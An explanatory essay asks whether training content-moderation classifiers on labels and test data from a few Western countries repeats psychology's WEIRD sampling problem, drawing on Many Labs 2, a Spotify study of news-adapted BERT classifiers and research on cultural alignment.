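# Does training a moderation classifier on media from a few countries repeat psychology's WEIRD sampling problem, and how can one test for it?

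## The WEIRD critique and how moderation classifiers are trained

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. It entered the field in 2010 as a criticism of sampling. Researchers had studied people from these societies, very often students, and presented the results as facts about people in general.

One can make a similar complaint about moderation classifiers (also called safety classifiers or, for chatbots, guard models), which online platforms use to score content for the probability that it breaks a rule or causes harm. These models learn what counts as harmful from examples that people have labelled, and both the examples and the people come from particular places. Some developers now try to fit a classifier to a particular culture by training it further on that country's news, as one podcast platform has done, but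 the labels and test data still come from a few mostly Western countries. Whether this repeats psychology's mistake depends on what that mistake was and which parts of a classifier could have the same problem.

### Two claims about psychology's samples

*The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) claimed that psychology had generalised from a narrow sample, and that the people in this sample are often unusual among human populations. These two claims need separate evidence.

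The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett reviewed the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. He found that 68% of the subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel), which hold about 12% of the world's population. The researchers came from the same places, with 73% of first authors at American universities and 99% at Western ones, so they had mostly studied people near them. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues estimated that a random American undergraduate was over 4,000 times more likely to take part in a study than a random person from outside the West.

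Henrich and colleagues name two circumstances in which it is reasonably safe to generalise from a narrow sample. One is that researchers have good evidence that the trait hardly varies between populations. The other is that the people in the sample are near the middle of the human range, so a conclusion about them is at least roughly right for most others. The claim that WEIRD people are unusual matters because it rules out the second circumstance.

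The Ultimatum Game is one of the clearer cases. An experimenter gives two strangers a sum of real money, and one of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share. They keep the money only if the responder accepts. Undergraduates in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer 40% to 50% of the total, and responders often reject anything below about 30%. If people cared only about money, responders would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as possible. By the mid-1990s some researchers took the undergraduates' behavior as evidence of evolved motives common to the whole species.

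Two projects then ran the game in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In some of the smallest societies, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them. In the second project, which compared 15 societies, American adults made the second-highest average offer, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the Dictator Game, a version in which the other player cannot refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia gave. In almost half of the societies, people also became more willing to reject offers as the offers grew too generous, which researchers had not observed in undergraduates.

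By then, the student data had shaped theory. Martin Nowak and two colleagues had built an evolutionary model of the game, which matched undergraduates' behaviour only when players could know one another's reputations. They concluded that reputation explains a human capacity for fairness. Henrich and colleagues remark that if Nowak's team had been Tsimane and had only Tsimane data, the model would have fitted without reputation, and they would have seen no need to add it.

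In the 2010 paper, Henrich and colleagues also limit their thesis. They expect people everywhere to share a good deal of basic psychology, and they take no position on whether culture, environment or genes produce the differences they report. Later work has challenged one of their most striking examples, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Data from the 1960s showed a strong effect in American undergraduates and none in San foragers of the Kalahari, and Henrich and colleagues treated the illusion as a by-product of growing up among carpentered corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, call this kind of explanation almost certainly false. The illusion occurs in other animals, in senses other than sight, and in people born blind who later gained their sight. Amir and Firestone also cite fieldwork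 from 1905 in which two forest peoples of India experienced it more strongly than the English did. The claim that WEIRD people are outliers therefore has to be argued separately for each trait, but this dispute doesn't affect the count of who took part in the studies.

### Many Labs 2 and the replies

If populations differ as much as the critique suggests, the same experiment should give different results in different places. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings were statistically significant in the original direction at the usual threshold. The median effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the repeats. Results varied only modestly between samples, and less than they varied between effects.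 The variation between samples was statistically significant for 11 of the 28 findings, mostly those with the largest effects, and an exploratory comparison of more and less WEIRD countries found little difference.

Will Gervais, a psychologist who works on cultural evolution, objected to how the team measured WEIRDness. They had found an index for each letter of the acronym, combined the five, and split the countries into two groups at the mean. Gervais (2021) pointed out in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* that this grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, and South Africa with China and India. A university in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, with gold-leaf pillars and students from 94 countries, counted as not rich. In his view, WEIRD was a reminder to think about human diversity and had not been designed as a scale.

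A more damaging reply is that the samples were, on average, culturally close to the United States. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, found that 39% of the participants came from the United States. All the sites were universities or Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, both of which favour educated people. The team then applied a measure of cultural distance that compares countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on values and beliefs. The average site in the 36-country study was 0.055 from the United States, closer than Germany, which is 0.069 away.

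Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also simulated a project with the same mix of countries, setting how strongly culture influenced the effect. Even when an effect of typical size vanished in the countries furthest from the United States, comparing more and less WEIRD samples detected the difference only 28% of the time. When the effect halved in those countries, the comparison detected the difference 4% of the time.

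Thirteen of the 28 findings did not reproduce. If an original result was a fluke, the effect will be absent in both Ohio and Uruguay, and its absence is no evidence that people in the two places think alike. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore expect no cultural variation in such cases. An effect could also average zero because it runs in opposite directions in different countries, but Klein and colleagues found significant variation in only one effect that was close to zero overall. That leaves roughly half of the findings as real tests of cultural difference. The project did show, as Gervais grants, that researchers can no longer easily blame a failed replication on where it was run.

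Three of the eight critics behind the 2024 paper wrote the original critique, so they had a thesis to defend. Their re-analysis replaced the two-way split with cultural distance and participants' countries of birth, but the result was substantively the same. They blame the limits of the data, which is plausible given the simulation, but this means their view remains untested here. The safest reading is that *Many Labs 2* shows little variation among students and online workers in societies culturally fairly close to the United States, and gives very little information about anyone else.

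In *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) raise a problem that sampling more countries would not solve. They accept that psychology's samples were too narrow, but doubt that different results always reveal different minds. In the Ultimatum Game, the Lamalera, who hunt collectively, make very generous offers, while the Tsimane and the Machiguenga, who farm alone, make very low ones. The experimenter never explains whose money it is. Lamalera players may assume it belongs to both people and Tsimane players may assume it is their own, so both groups may be acting on much the same idea of fairness. Baumard and Sperber propose telling both groups where the money came from and how the players are related, then checking whether the gap remains. The same doubt arises whenever people in two countries label a post differently, since they may hold different norms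 or may be interpreting the post differently under a shared norm.

### From text to a moderation decision

A moderation classifier is built in stages, and geography can influence each one. For example, in a small academic project, *Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection*, Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023) built a detector of xenophobic tweets in Spanish.

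They began with text, searching for tweets posted within 520 kilometres of Madrid or 1,200 kilometres of a point in southern Ecuador, using lists of nationalities, country names and nicknames for immigrants. From the 75,834 tweets this produced, they drew 2,500 from Spain and 1,500 from Latin America. Such keyword lists are common because hateful posts are rare and a random sample would contain few. But they also restrict what a model can learn, since an unlisted insult will reach the training data only if it happens to appear in a post with a listed term.

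A rater is a person who marks content as harmful or acceptable, whether a paid annotator or a platform's own moderator. Two raters labelled each tweet xenophobic, non-xenophobic or ambiguous, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed or were both unsure. The final labels marked 554 tweets (13.9%) as xenophobic. The first two raters agreed on 88% of the tweets, but because most tweets were non-xenophobic, they would have agreed on just under 80% if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), was 0.44, which Castillo-López and colleagues describe as moderate.

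*From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a survey of hate speech datasets, reports that all three raters were Latin American, so the labels on the tweets from Spain record how Latin American readers took them. The raters followed guidelines adapted, with small changes, from an earlier dataset, including a definition of xenophobia. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, a short book in a Cambridge series, extends the WEIRD critique from psychology's participants to its theories, methods and institutions. In a classifier, the counterpart to these would be the rating guidelines, which can carry one society's assumptions even if the raters come from everywhere.

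Castillo-López and colleagues set aside 30% of the labelled tweets for testing and used the rest to fine-tune BETO, a Spanish version of Google's language model BERT. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen body of data. The model scores each tweet, and the training procedure compares the score with the rater's label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. The procedure went through the data five times, and the team kept the version that did best on a small portion reserved for choosing between versions.

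BETO had already learned Spanish from Wikipedia, among other sources, and contributions to the Spanish Wikipedia are also geographically uneven. In 2017, about 39% of its edits came from Spain, which ranks only fourth by number of native Spanish speakers.

The trained model gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and the platform removes posts that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a moderator. Two measures of the classifier's performance are recall, the share of harmful posts it flags, and precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful. Suppose three harmful posts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two acceptable ones score 0.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier flags two posts, both harmful, so precision is 100% and recall is two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 100%, but one of the four flagged posts is acceptable, so precision drops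 to 75%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five posts above make six pairs of one harmful and one acceptable post, and the harmful post scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC can hide a practical failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were half as high in another country, AUROC there would still be 0.83, but no post would reach the threshold of 0.6.

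Recall, precision and AUROC are all calculated as if the labels were correct. When every label comes from raters in one country, a score of 1 means only that the classifier agrees perfectly with those raters.

### Three ways in which a new country can differ

Statisticians call a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on "shift". Three kinds of shift matter when a classifier is used outside the countries its training data came from, and each needs a different fix.

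**Covariate shift** means that the text itself differs, for example in its slang, topics and names. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (2024) describes a sexist tweet posted in Argentina under a story about a celebrity and her personal trainer. The tweet played on the word "pingo", which means both "horse" and "penis" there. A Spaniard who learned this slang would quite possibly judge the tweet as an Argentine does, but training data from Spain would seldom contain it. Adding local text is an obvious remedy but not a certain one. A version of BETO fine-tuned for the dialect missed this tweet, while two larger general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, recognised the slang and classed the tweet as an attack on women.

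**Prevalence shift** means that the share of harmful content differs. Imagine a classifier that catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, in both of two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Harmful posts caught | 800 | 80 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
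| Precision | 64% | 14% |

The model separates harmful from acceptable posts equally well in both countries, and its AUROC is the same. But in country B, about six of every seven flagged posts are acceptable. A new threshold may be enough to fix this if someone knows the local share of harmful content. Research datasets are a poor guide to that share. In the four that Castillo-López and colleagues used, the hateful share ranges from 13.9% to 50%, and the 50% comes from a dataset built by collecting a thousand hateful and a thousand non-hateful tweets.

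**Concept shift** means that people in two countries judge the same text differently. Castillo-López and colleagues give the example "Anda a tu casa a fregar". In Spain "fregar" means to scrub, so the sentence tells someone to go home and do the dishes, which can be misogynistic when said to a woman. In Ecuador the verb can also mean to annoy people or to have fun, and most readers there would take the sentence as "go home and have some fun" or "go and bother somebody at home", with no slur in it. A Spaniard and an Ecuadorian may object to misogyny equally and still label the sentence differently because they understand it differently, which is the situation Baumard and Sperber describe. In other cases, readers will understand a text the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

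Whatever the cause, a classifier whose only input is the text must give the sentence the same score in both countries, so a single threshold will misclassify it in one of them. More tweets labelled in Spain would only make the classifier more confident in the Spanish reading. It needs each post's country as an input, and labels from people who live in that country.

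## A podcast platform's models trained on national news

In 2023 Chan and colleagues, most of them at the audio streaming company Spotify, proposed adapting a moderation classifier to a country by training it on that country's news before teaching it to recognise violations. They built ten such models and tested them on podcast transcripts. A platform like Spotify has one set of rules worldwide, but local moderators know things about politics and slang that a general model lacks, and the researchers hoped that news would supply some of this knowledge. They wanted each model to output the probability that a passage breaks the rules and a written explanation of how people in that country might take it.

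All ten models started from BERT, a now-dated model that Google released in 2018. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), which two of the same researchers co-wrote, describes platforms that put their rules into the instructions for a large language model, which can then apply them without a labelled training set. Someone still has to check the results against human labels, so it still matters where the labellers live. Palla and colleagues did this check with 2,115 playlist requests labelled by moderators. Two wordings of the same policy were almost equally accurate (78.9% and 79.0%), but the model classified some requests differently depending on the wording.

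Spotify told congressional staff that it uses AI to review new and edited podcasts and sends less clear cases to people, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Prescription for Harm* (2026). The 2023 models are worth studying as an experiment, whatever Spotify uses today.

### Three rounds of training

Chan and colleagues say they worked with ten regions but list only nine: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Nigeria, Malaysia, South Africa, Hong Kong, Kenya and India. Their results show that the tenth is the United States. For each region, they took the 50 most popular news sources and collected articles from the previous 30 days. They kept the 50,000 articles that had spread most on social media, or all if there were fewer. They call each region's articles its media diet.

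BERT is an encoder, which converts a text into a list of numbers that capture much of its meaning. Chan and colleagues joined it to a decoder, which turns such numbers back into text. In the first round, they trained the pair to summarise the news articles by imitating summaries generated with BART, an existing model that had learned to summarise from CNN articles. They preferred this to BERT's original exercise of guessing hidden words because summarising also trains the decoder and is closer to writing an explanation.

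In the second round, the models learned to explain violations. Moderators had labelled short passages of podcast transcripts, called snippets, and explained in writing why each violating snippet broke the rules. Each model trained first on only its own country's violations. It then trained on the explanations from every country, because its own country had too few for it to learn to write coherently.

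In the third round, Chan and colleagues used only the encoder and froze its weights. They trained a small classifier, called a classification head, on the encoder's output to predict whether a snippet was a violation. The head could use only the distinctions that the encoder already made, so training on the news could help only through what the encoder had learned from it.

Chan and colleagues chose BERT partly because it was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books rather than the wider web. They wanted a starting point with little cultural slant, so that later differences between the models would come from the news. That is a sensible aim for an experiment, although Wikipedia covers some places more than others. This version of BERT was trained on English text, so the media diets of Hong Kong and Malaysia can at best reflect the English-language press there.

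The design also depends on Chan and colleagues' stated assumption that training a model on a region's news makes it culturally attuned to that region. A model can learn from news what people in a country are talking about, but it is less clear that a month of popular articles would also teach it what they find unacceptable.

### Whose judgements the labels record

The news came from ten regions, but almost everything after it came from four countries.

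| Stage | Material | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| News training | Up to 50,000 articles per region | All ten regions |
| Violating snippets | 2,822 | 2,791 from the US, UK, Australia and Canada; 31 from elsewhere |
| Acceptable snippets | 4,393 | The same four countries only |
| Tests of accuracy | Labelled snippets | The same four countries only |
| Ranking of explanations | 20 pieces of content, 10 moderators | The same four countries only |

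So 98.9% of the violations came from four Western countries with about 6% of the world's people. Arnett found that 96% of psychology's research subjects came from a somewhat larger group of Western countries.

The other six regions (Nigeria, Kenya, India, Malaysia, South Africa and Hong Kong) had 31 violations between them, about five each, and no acceptable snippets. It is therefore impossible to calculate an AUROC for content from any of them with these data. Chan and colleagues tested the models trained on news from those regions only on podcasts from the four Western countries.

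The missing snippets also affect training. A classification head needs examples of both classes, so the Kenyan model's head can't have learned from Kenyan labels alone. The model was trained on Kenyan news, but nearly all its examples of violations came from American, British, Canadian and Australian moderators.

Even in the four countries, the moderators saw only snippets that software had already flagged. This filter works like the keyword lists used to collect tweets. Violations make up 39% of the snippets, surely far above their share of all podcasts. The acceptable snippets are the software's false alarms, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary speech. Any violation the software missed is absent from both training and testing.

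Spotify's enforcement figures suggest how much a platform's detection can miss. The company took action against 87 podcast accounts over drug-related content in 2024. In May 2025 CNN and others reported on podcasts that advertised opioids, and by November Spotify had acted against more than 3,500 accounts that year, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority. Some of the rise may reflect a real increase in spam, and Spotify says the podcasts contained little speech, so they differ from the snippets that Chan and colleagues used. Still, a test set made only of flagged items can't show how many harmful items went unflagged. If the software is worse at recognising violations in Nigerian English, for example, Nigeria will appear to have fewer violations than it does.

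The moderators labelled violations of Spotify's global rules. When something broke no rule but seemed worrying in its local context, they recorded it separately as an "FYI lead" to warn the people who write the guidelines. A classifier trained on the violation labels therefore learns how local moderators apply the global rules. What they label as violations may differ a good deal from what people in their country would want removed.

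### Scores at home and abroad

Chan and colleagues first checked whether the news training had made the models differ. They had each model summarise news from every region and compared the results with reference summaries using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Eight of the ten models made their largest gains on news from their own region. The exceptions were the Kenya and Hong Kong models, which Chan and colleagues suspect had too little training data.

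This shows that the models learned something regional, but it may only have been vocabulary. BART wrote the reference summaries for every region, so a high score on Nigerian news means that a model's wording was close to BART's. A Nigerian editor's summary might have led with a different point and scored worse. The articles in each media diet also came from a single month, when the same politicians, teams and court cases would have kept appearing. A model trained on those names would reproduce them more easily, and this alone could give it an advantage on news from its own region.

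The more relevant test is how well the models separated violating from acceptable snippets. The results form part of what one could call a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each country's model and a column for each country's test set. They cover ten models but only four test sets.

The US model had the highest AUROC on American content (0.948), and the UK model had the highest on British content (0.880). Chan and colleagues report that both leads are statistically significant. On Canadian content, the US model clearly beat the Canadian one, 0.891 to 0.839. There was no clear winner on Australian content, where the UK model scored 0.925 and the Australian model 0.918. All ten adapted models beat the base model, a version of BERT that had not been trained on the news.

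Only scores on the same country's content are comparable. The US model's 0.948 and the UK model's 0.880 come from different snippets, and the American ones may have been easier, so the gap doesn't show that the US model is better.

The model trained on a country's own news did best in only two of the four countries, though Chan and colleagues conclude that such a model is generally the best one for its market. If the winner in each country were picked at random from the four Western models, the home model would win in at least two countries about 26% of the time. The sizes of the leads are more informative than this count, and the American lead is large.

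The six models trained on news from elsewhere generally did worse on Western content, as Chan and colleagues say they expected. Each model may do best on content from its own country, or the six may be weaker everywhere, for instance because they had less news or fewer local violations to learn from. Only testing them on content from their own countries could distinguish between these explanations.

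### News and labels changed together

The American and British wins aren't good evidence for training on local news, because the models differed in more than their news. Each model also trained on its own country's violations at the start of the second round, and each had its own classification head. The UK model had therefore learned from both British news and British moderators' decisions, and its score doesn't show which helped.

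Chan and colleagues suggest that the US model beat the Canadian one on Canadian content because the American data contained more violations to learn from. If the supply of labels can outweigh local news in Canada, it may also explain part of the US model's lead on American content. One could separate the effects of news and labels by training one model on British news with American labels and another on American news with British labels, using the same number of labels for each.

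The comparison with the base model has a similar problem. The adapted models' encoders were trained on the news and then on the moderators' explanations of violations in podcasts. Chan and colleagues kept the base model's encoder frozen throughout and trained only its head, on labels from all four countries. The base model's lower score could be due to its encoder's lack of training on the news, on the explanations, or on both. A better control would have been a version of BERT trained on the explanations but not on the news.

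Even if the news did help, the reason may have little to do with culture. Chan and colleagues point out that any recent news brings a model up to date, and that this effect is larger because they chose an old base model, BERT. For example, BERT predates the COVID-19 pandemic, and medical misinformation is one of the categories the moderators labelled, so a month of news from almost any country would have helped with that category.

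The Indian model shows how easily one can read culture into these scores. It did much better than the base model on British content, and Chan and colleagues suggest this is partly due to the legacy of colonisation and the English-language media the two countries share. However, every adapted model beat the base model. Every region in the study except the United Kingdom was also once under British rule, including the United States, so colonial history gives no reason to single out India.

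Chan and colleagues also found that, among snippets that moderators had labelled as violations, the US model gave higher scores to those from the United States than to those from elsewhere. The gap was wide for hate content and medical misinformation, and small for incitement to harm. They argue that incitement leaves less room for cultural interpretation, which seems reasonable, but the US model had also trained on more American examples.

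In the hate and medical categories, the US model again scored American FYI leads noticeably differently from foreign ones, although these items broke no global rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model may be sensitive to local concerns. They may be right, and such a model could help spot emerging problems. But if a model gives higher scores to both violating and merely worrying content from its own country, a platform that uses one threshold everywhere will catch more violations there and also remove more permitted speech.

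### Correcting for overlapping splits

The claim that the UK model did best on British content also depends on how one calculates its statistical significance. Chan and colleagues randomly split the labelled snippets into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this ten times, so each model had ten scores per country. They compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. A larger t means chance is a less likely explanation for the difference.

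The test treats the ten scores as independent, but they come from the same pool of snippets. Any two training sets share about 80% of their snippets, and any two test sets share about 20%. Ten repeated splits therefore give much less information than ten new samples would. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (1998) compared several statistical tests in situations where two learning methods were equally good. A t-test on repeated random splits showed a difference far too often, and he recommended never using it.

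Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. Let *s*² be the variance of the scores across *J* splits. If the scores were independent, the variance of their average would be *s*²/*J*. If instead every pair of scores has correlation ρ, two things go wrong. The average varies more than this formula implies, and *s*² is itself too small, because correlated scores stay close together. Allowing for both gives

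variance of the average = *s*² × (1/*J* + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The ten scores alone aren't enough to estimate ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio set it equal to the share of the data used for testing. With 80/20 splits, ρ is 0.2 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.25, the ratio of test-set size to training-set size. For ten splits, the number in brackets rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √(0.35/0.10), or about 1.87, and every t-value shrinks by the same factor.

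| Test content | Comparison | Reported t | Corrected t | Corrected p (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US model ahead of the others | 12.29 | 6.57 | below 0.001 |
| United Kingdom | UK model ahead of the others | 2.50 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| Canada | US model ahead of the Canadian model | 5.34 | 2.85 | 0.01 |
| Australia | UK model ahead of the Australian model | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

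The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For the UK model, the p-value rises from 0.022 to about 0.20. The American result stays well below 0.05. The Canadian result also stays below it, but in Canada the home model lost. The home model therefore has a statistically secure lead in only one of the four countries, the United States.

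These corrected values are approximations. Nadeau and Bengio's value for ρ is an informed guess, and they designed the correction for comparing two methods split by split. Welch's test compares only the two averages, but *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of models for Parkinson's disease, also applies the correction to a Welch-type test. If Chan and colleagues tested all the models on the same ten splits, a split-by-split comparison might detect a smaller difference, because an unusually hard test set would lower both models' scores. The UK model may be the best on British content, but the reported test is weak evidence of that.

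Running more splits would not have helped much. With 100 splits instead of ten, the uncorrected standard error would fall by about two thirds but the corrected one by only 14%, because the 0.25 in the formula does not depend on the number of splits. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example with 50 splits, each using 90% of the data for training, in which the correction reduces t from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091. The practical remedy is to collect more labelled content.

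The correction also accounts only for uncertainty from how the snippets were split. Each region's media diet covered one month, and a different month might have produced a better or worse model. Testing this would require repeating the news training with articles from several periods.

### Ten moderators rank the explanations

A model's explanations might reveal local knowledge that its scores do not. Chan and colleagues asked ten moderators, three each from the UK and the US and two each from Canada and Australia, to rank explanations of 20 pieces of content. For each piece, the moderators saw one explanation from their own country's model and one each from the Hong Kong, Malaysian and Nigerian models. The British, American and Canadian moderators ranked their own country's explanation first more often than any other, but the Australian moderators did not.

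If all four models were equally good, the home model would come top in at least three of the four countries only about 5% of the time, which is some evidence that the moderators' preference was real. But the preference is hard to interpret, because the home models had trained on plenty of explanations by moderators from the same country, while the other three had trained on almost no local explanations. A British moderator may have preferred the UK model because it wrote like a British moderator, not because of the news it had trained on. Comparing the UK model with the US or Australian one would have been a harder test.

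The moderators also showed little measurable agreement with one another. Chan and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking and can't go below 0, although they describe it as running from −1 to 1. With so few raters, even random rankings give a W well above 0, averaging 0.50 for two raters and 0.33 for three. The Canadian pair scored 0.56 and the three British moderators 0.40, both close to chance. The Americans, at 0.52, and the Australians, at 0.71, were further above chance. None of the four results was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.31, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect subtler effects.

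They also take the high Australian W as a sign that Australian moderators found the explanations better aligned with their culture. But W measures only how much raters agree with one another, and raters can agree that an explanation is bad. The Australian moderators agreed most and were the only group that did not favour their own country's model.

The one example that Chan and colleagues give in full is from an Australian podcast. The speaker criticised the Voice, a proposal to give Indigenous Australians representation under the country's constitution, and presented it as a step towards an Aboriginal parliament. Moderators marked the passage as an FYI lead, meaning it broke no rule but was worth watching. The US model gave it a 13% probability of being a violation, and the Australian model gave it 45%. Chan and colleagues think the Australian model captured the context better.

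One can see why, since the higher score would be more likely to bring the passage to a moderator's attention. But the passage was not a violation, so the American model's score was closer to the official label. The Australian model's explanation also misquotes the speaker's "package deal" as "race deal". The American model's explanation is confused too, and refers to "Albanese conspiracy discussions" (Anthony Albanese was the prime minister). A single example from two models that were small by today's standards is weak evidence of whether local news improves explanations in general.

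### Extending the models to untested countries

Chan and colleagues write that they had few moderator labels from outside the four Western markets, which makes it hard to assess the full effect of cultural training. They also note that the four markets resemble one another, which may leave less for such training to improve, and they present summarising as only a starting point for measuring cultural attunement. They say the framework can be extended to other regions.

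This is a fair answer to the charge that the method is limited to Western countries. News is available almost everywhere, and the same three rounds of training would work with labels from Nairobi or Lagos. But this answer doesn't show how accurate the existing Kenyan and Nigerian models are. Those models are already trained on national news, and the expensive part would be paying people in each country to label enough violating and acceptable content.

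Later developers have tried to avoid that cost. *CultureGuard* (2025), for example, uses a language model to rewrite existing safety examples with a region's names, idioms and festivals while keeping their message and intent. This could help with covariate shift, but it doesn't show whether people in the region would judge the message differently.

Researchers could already test moderation models outside the West by 2024. *CulturePark* (2024) fine-tuned separate models for eight cultures, including Arabic and Bengali, on text generated by GPT-3.5. It then tested each model on moderation tasks for that model's culture, such as detecting hate speech and threats. The models outperformed GPT-4, then a much stronger general model, for five of the eight cultures and came close for the other three.

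## The main views on whether the WEIRD problem carries over

The podcast models that Chan and colleagues built learned what counts as a violation almost entirely from moderators in four Western countries. People who accept this can still disagree about whether it repeats psychology's mistake. Some researchers argue that AI has inherited the WEIRD problem, and others warn that matching local values can conflict with human rights. Two other views are mostly implicit in how people build and test models. One is that a local model needs only local data, and the other is that a rater's country matters less than critics think.

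### The same fault in the text, the labels and the tests

The best-known evidence that the problem carries over concerns large language models, not moderation classifiers. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. They asked each question 1,000 times to get a range of answers like a national sample's. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany, and least similar to those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the similarity between GPT's answers and the population's fell as the country's cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70.

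That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure of cultural distance also comes from World Values Survey answers. If GPT answers like an American, its similarity to other countries will fall almost automatically with their distance from the United States. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the team gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies tend to choose the pair in the same category, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

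Atari and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote the original critique, call this "WEIRD in, WEIRD out." They think the training text is the most likely cause, but they did not test this by training models on different text. They also found that GPT was an outlier from every human population on some dimensions of the survey data, so a model can be closer to Americans than to anyone else and still not be very close to them.

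They extend the point to moderation by noting that societies have different norms about what is harmful or offensive, and by asking whose feedback companies use to make models safe. The same question applies to a classifier's training text, labels, and test set.

Training text can be slanted even if nobody labels it. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in language technology or harmful content, most of whom worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. One who had worked on Arabic at Meta pointed out that Western media mostly print "Allahu Akbar" in stories about terrorism. A model trained on those stories learns to link the phrase with violence, although Arabic speakers use it to express everyday joy and sorrow. A model fine-tuned on American media could pick up the same association.

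Labels can cause a classifier to miss harmful content or flag harmless content. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, applied American standards to Kenyan posts. Americans use "dawg" for a friend, but in Kenya it is disrespectful. Americans tend to hear "fat" as an insult, but the researcher said that in Africa it suggests beauty and wealth. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a study of models that detect hateful memes, warns that a model aligned with Western norms may make both errors elsewhere, missing content that is harmful there and removing content that is harmless.

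A narrow test set is arguably the worst of the three faults because it hides the other two. Suppose a classifier learns from American raters that "fat" is always an insult. If Americans also label the test posts, the classifier's score will rise as it matches their judgement more closely, and only labels from Kenyans would reveal the error. The podcast models' accuracy tests have this weakness.

Nobody can assume that judgements of harm meet either of Henrich and colleagues' two conditions for generalising safely, so the burden of proof is on whoever uses a classifier in a new country.

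However, evidence of actual harm is still limited. Interviews provide examples but don't measure error rates, and a model whose answers to a values survey resemble New Zealanders' might still recognise a threat made in Nairobi.

### A local model makes only a local claim

Part of psychology's mistake was to overstate whom its results applied to. Similarly, training a classifier on data from a few countries becomes a fault when someone uses or advertises it more widely. A developer who trains a model on British news and British labels and offers it only to British moderators makes no claim about Kenya, so the lack of Kenyan data is no more a fault than it would be in a British opinion poll.

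Developers seldom argue this outright, but one can infer it from how some define their task. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter for chatbots that work in Arabic and English. The filter scores each answer for harmlessness and, separately, for fit with Arab culture. If a user asks whether eating frog meat is all right, a chatbot might reply that it is safe and a delicacy. An ordinary safety filter would pass this answer, though it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies.

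Fatehkia and colleagues aim to cover only norms that Arab societies widely share. They started from complaints by users of an Arabic chatbot, chose topics on which Arab and Western answers would differ sharply, and deliberately left out differences between Arab communities. These choices don't commit them to any claim about Indonesia or Nigeria. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* similarly limits the role of local models, recommending small ones to catch slang and cultural nuance alongside large general ones for broad oversight.

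This is a good defence of the British and American podcast models, which Chan and colleagues tested on content from those markets. But a claim about one place still needs a good sample of that place. Only three people rated the answers in FanarGuard's cultural test, though Arab societies have more than 400 million members. Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that so few raters may not represent the region. They used four general-purpose language models to score the answers in the training data, so the filter learned about Arab values from those models' scores. Psychology had a similar sampling problem, since undergraduates are not a good sample even of Americans.

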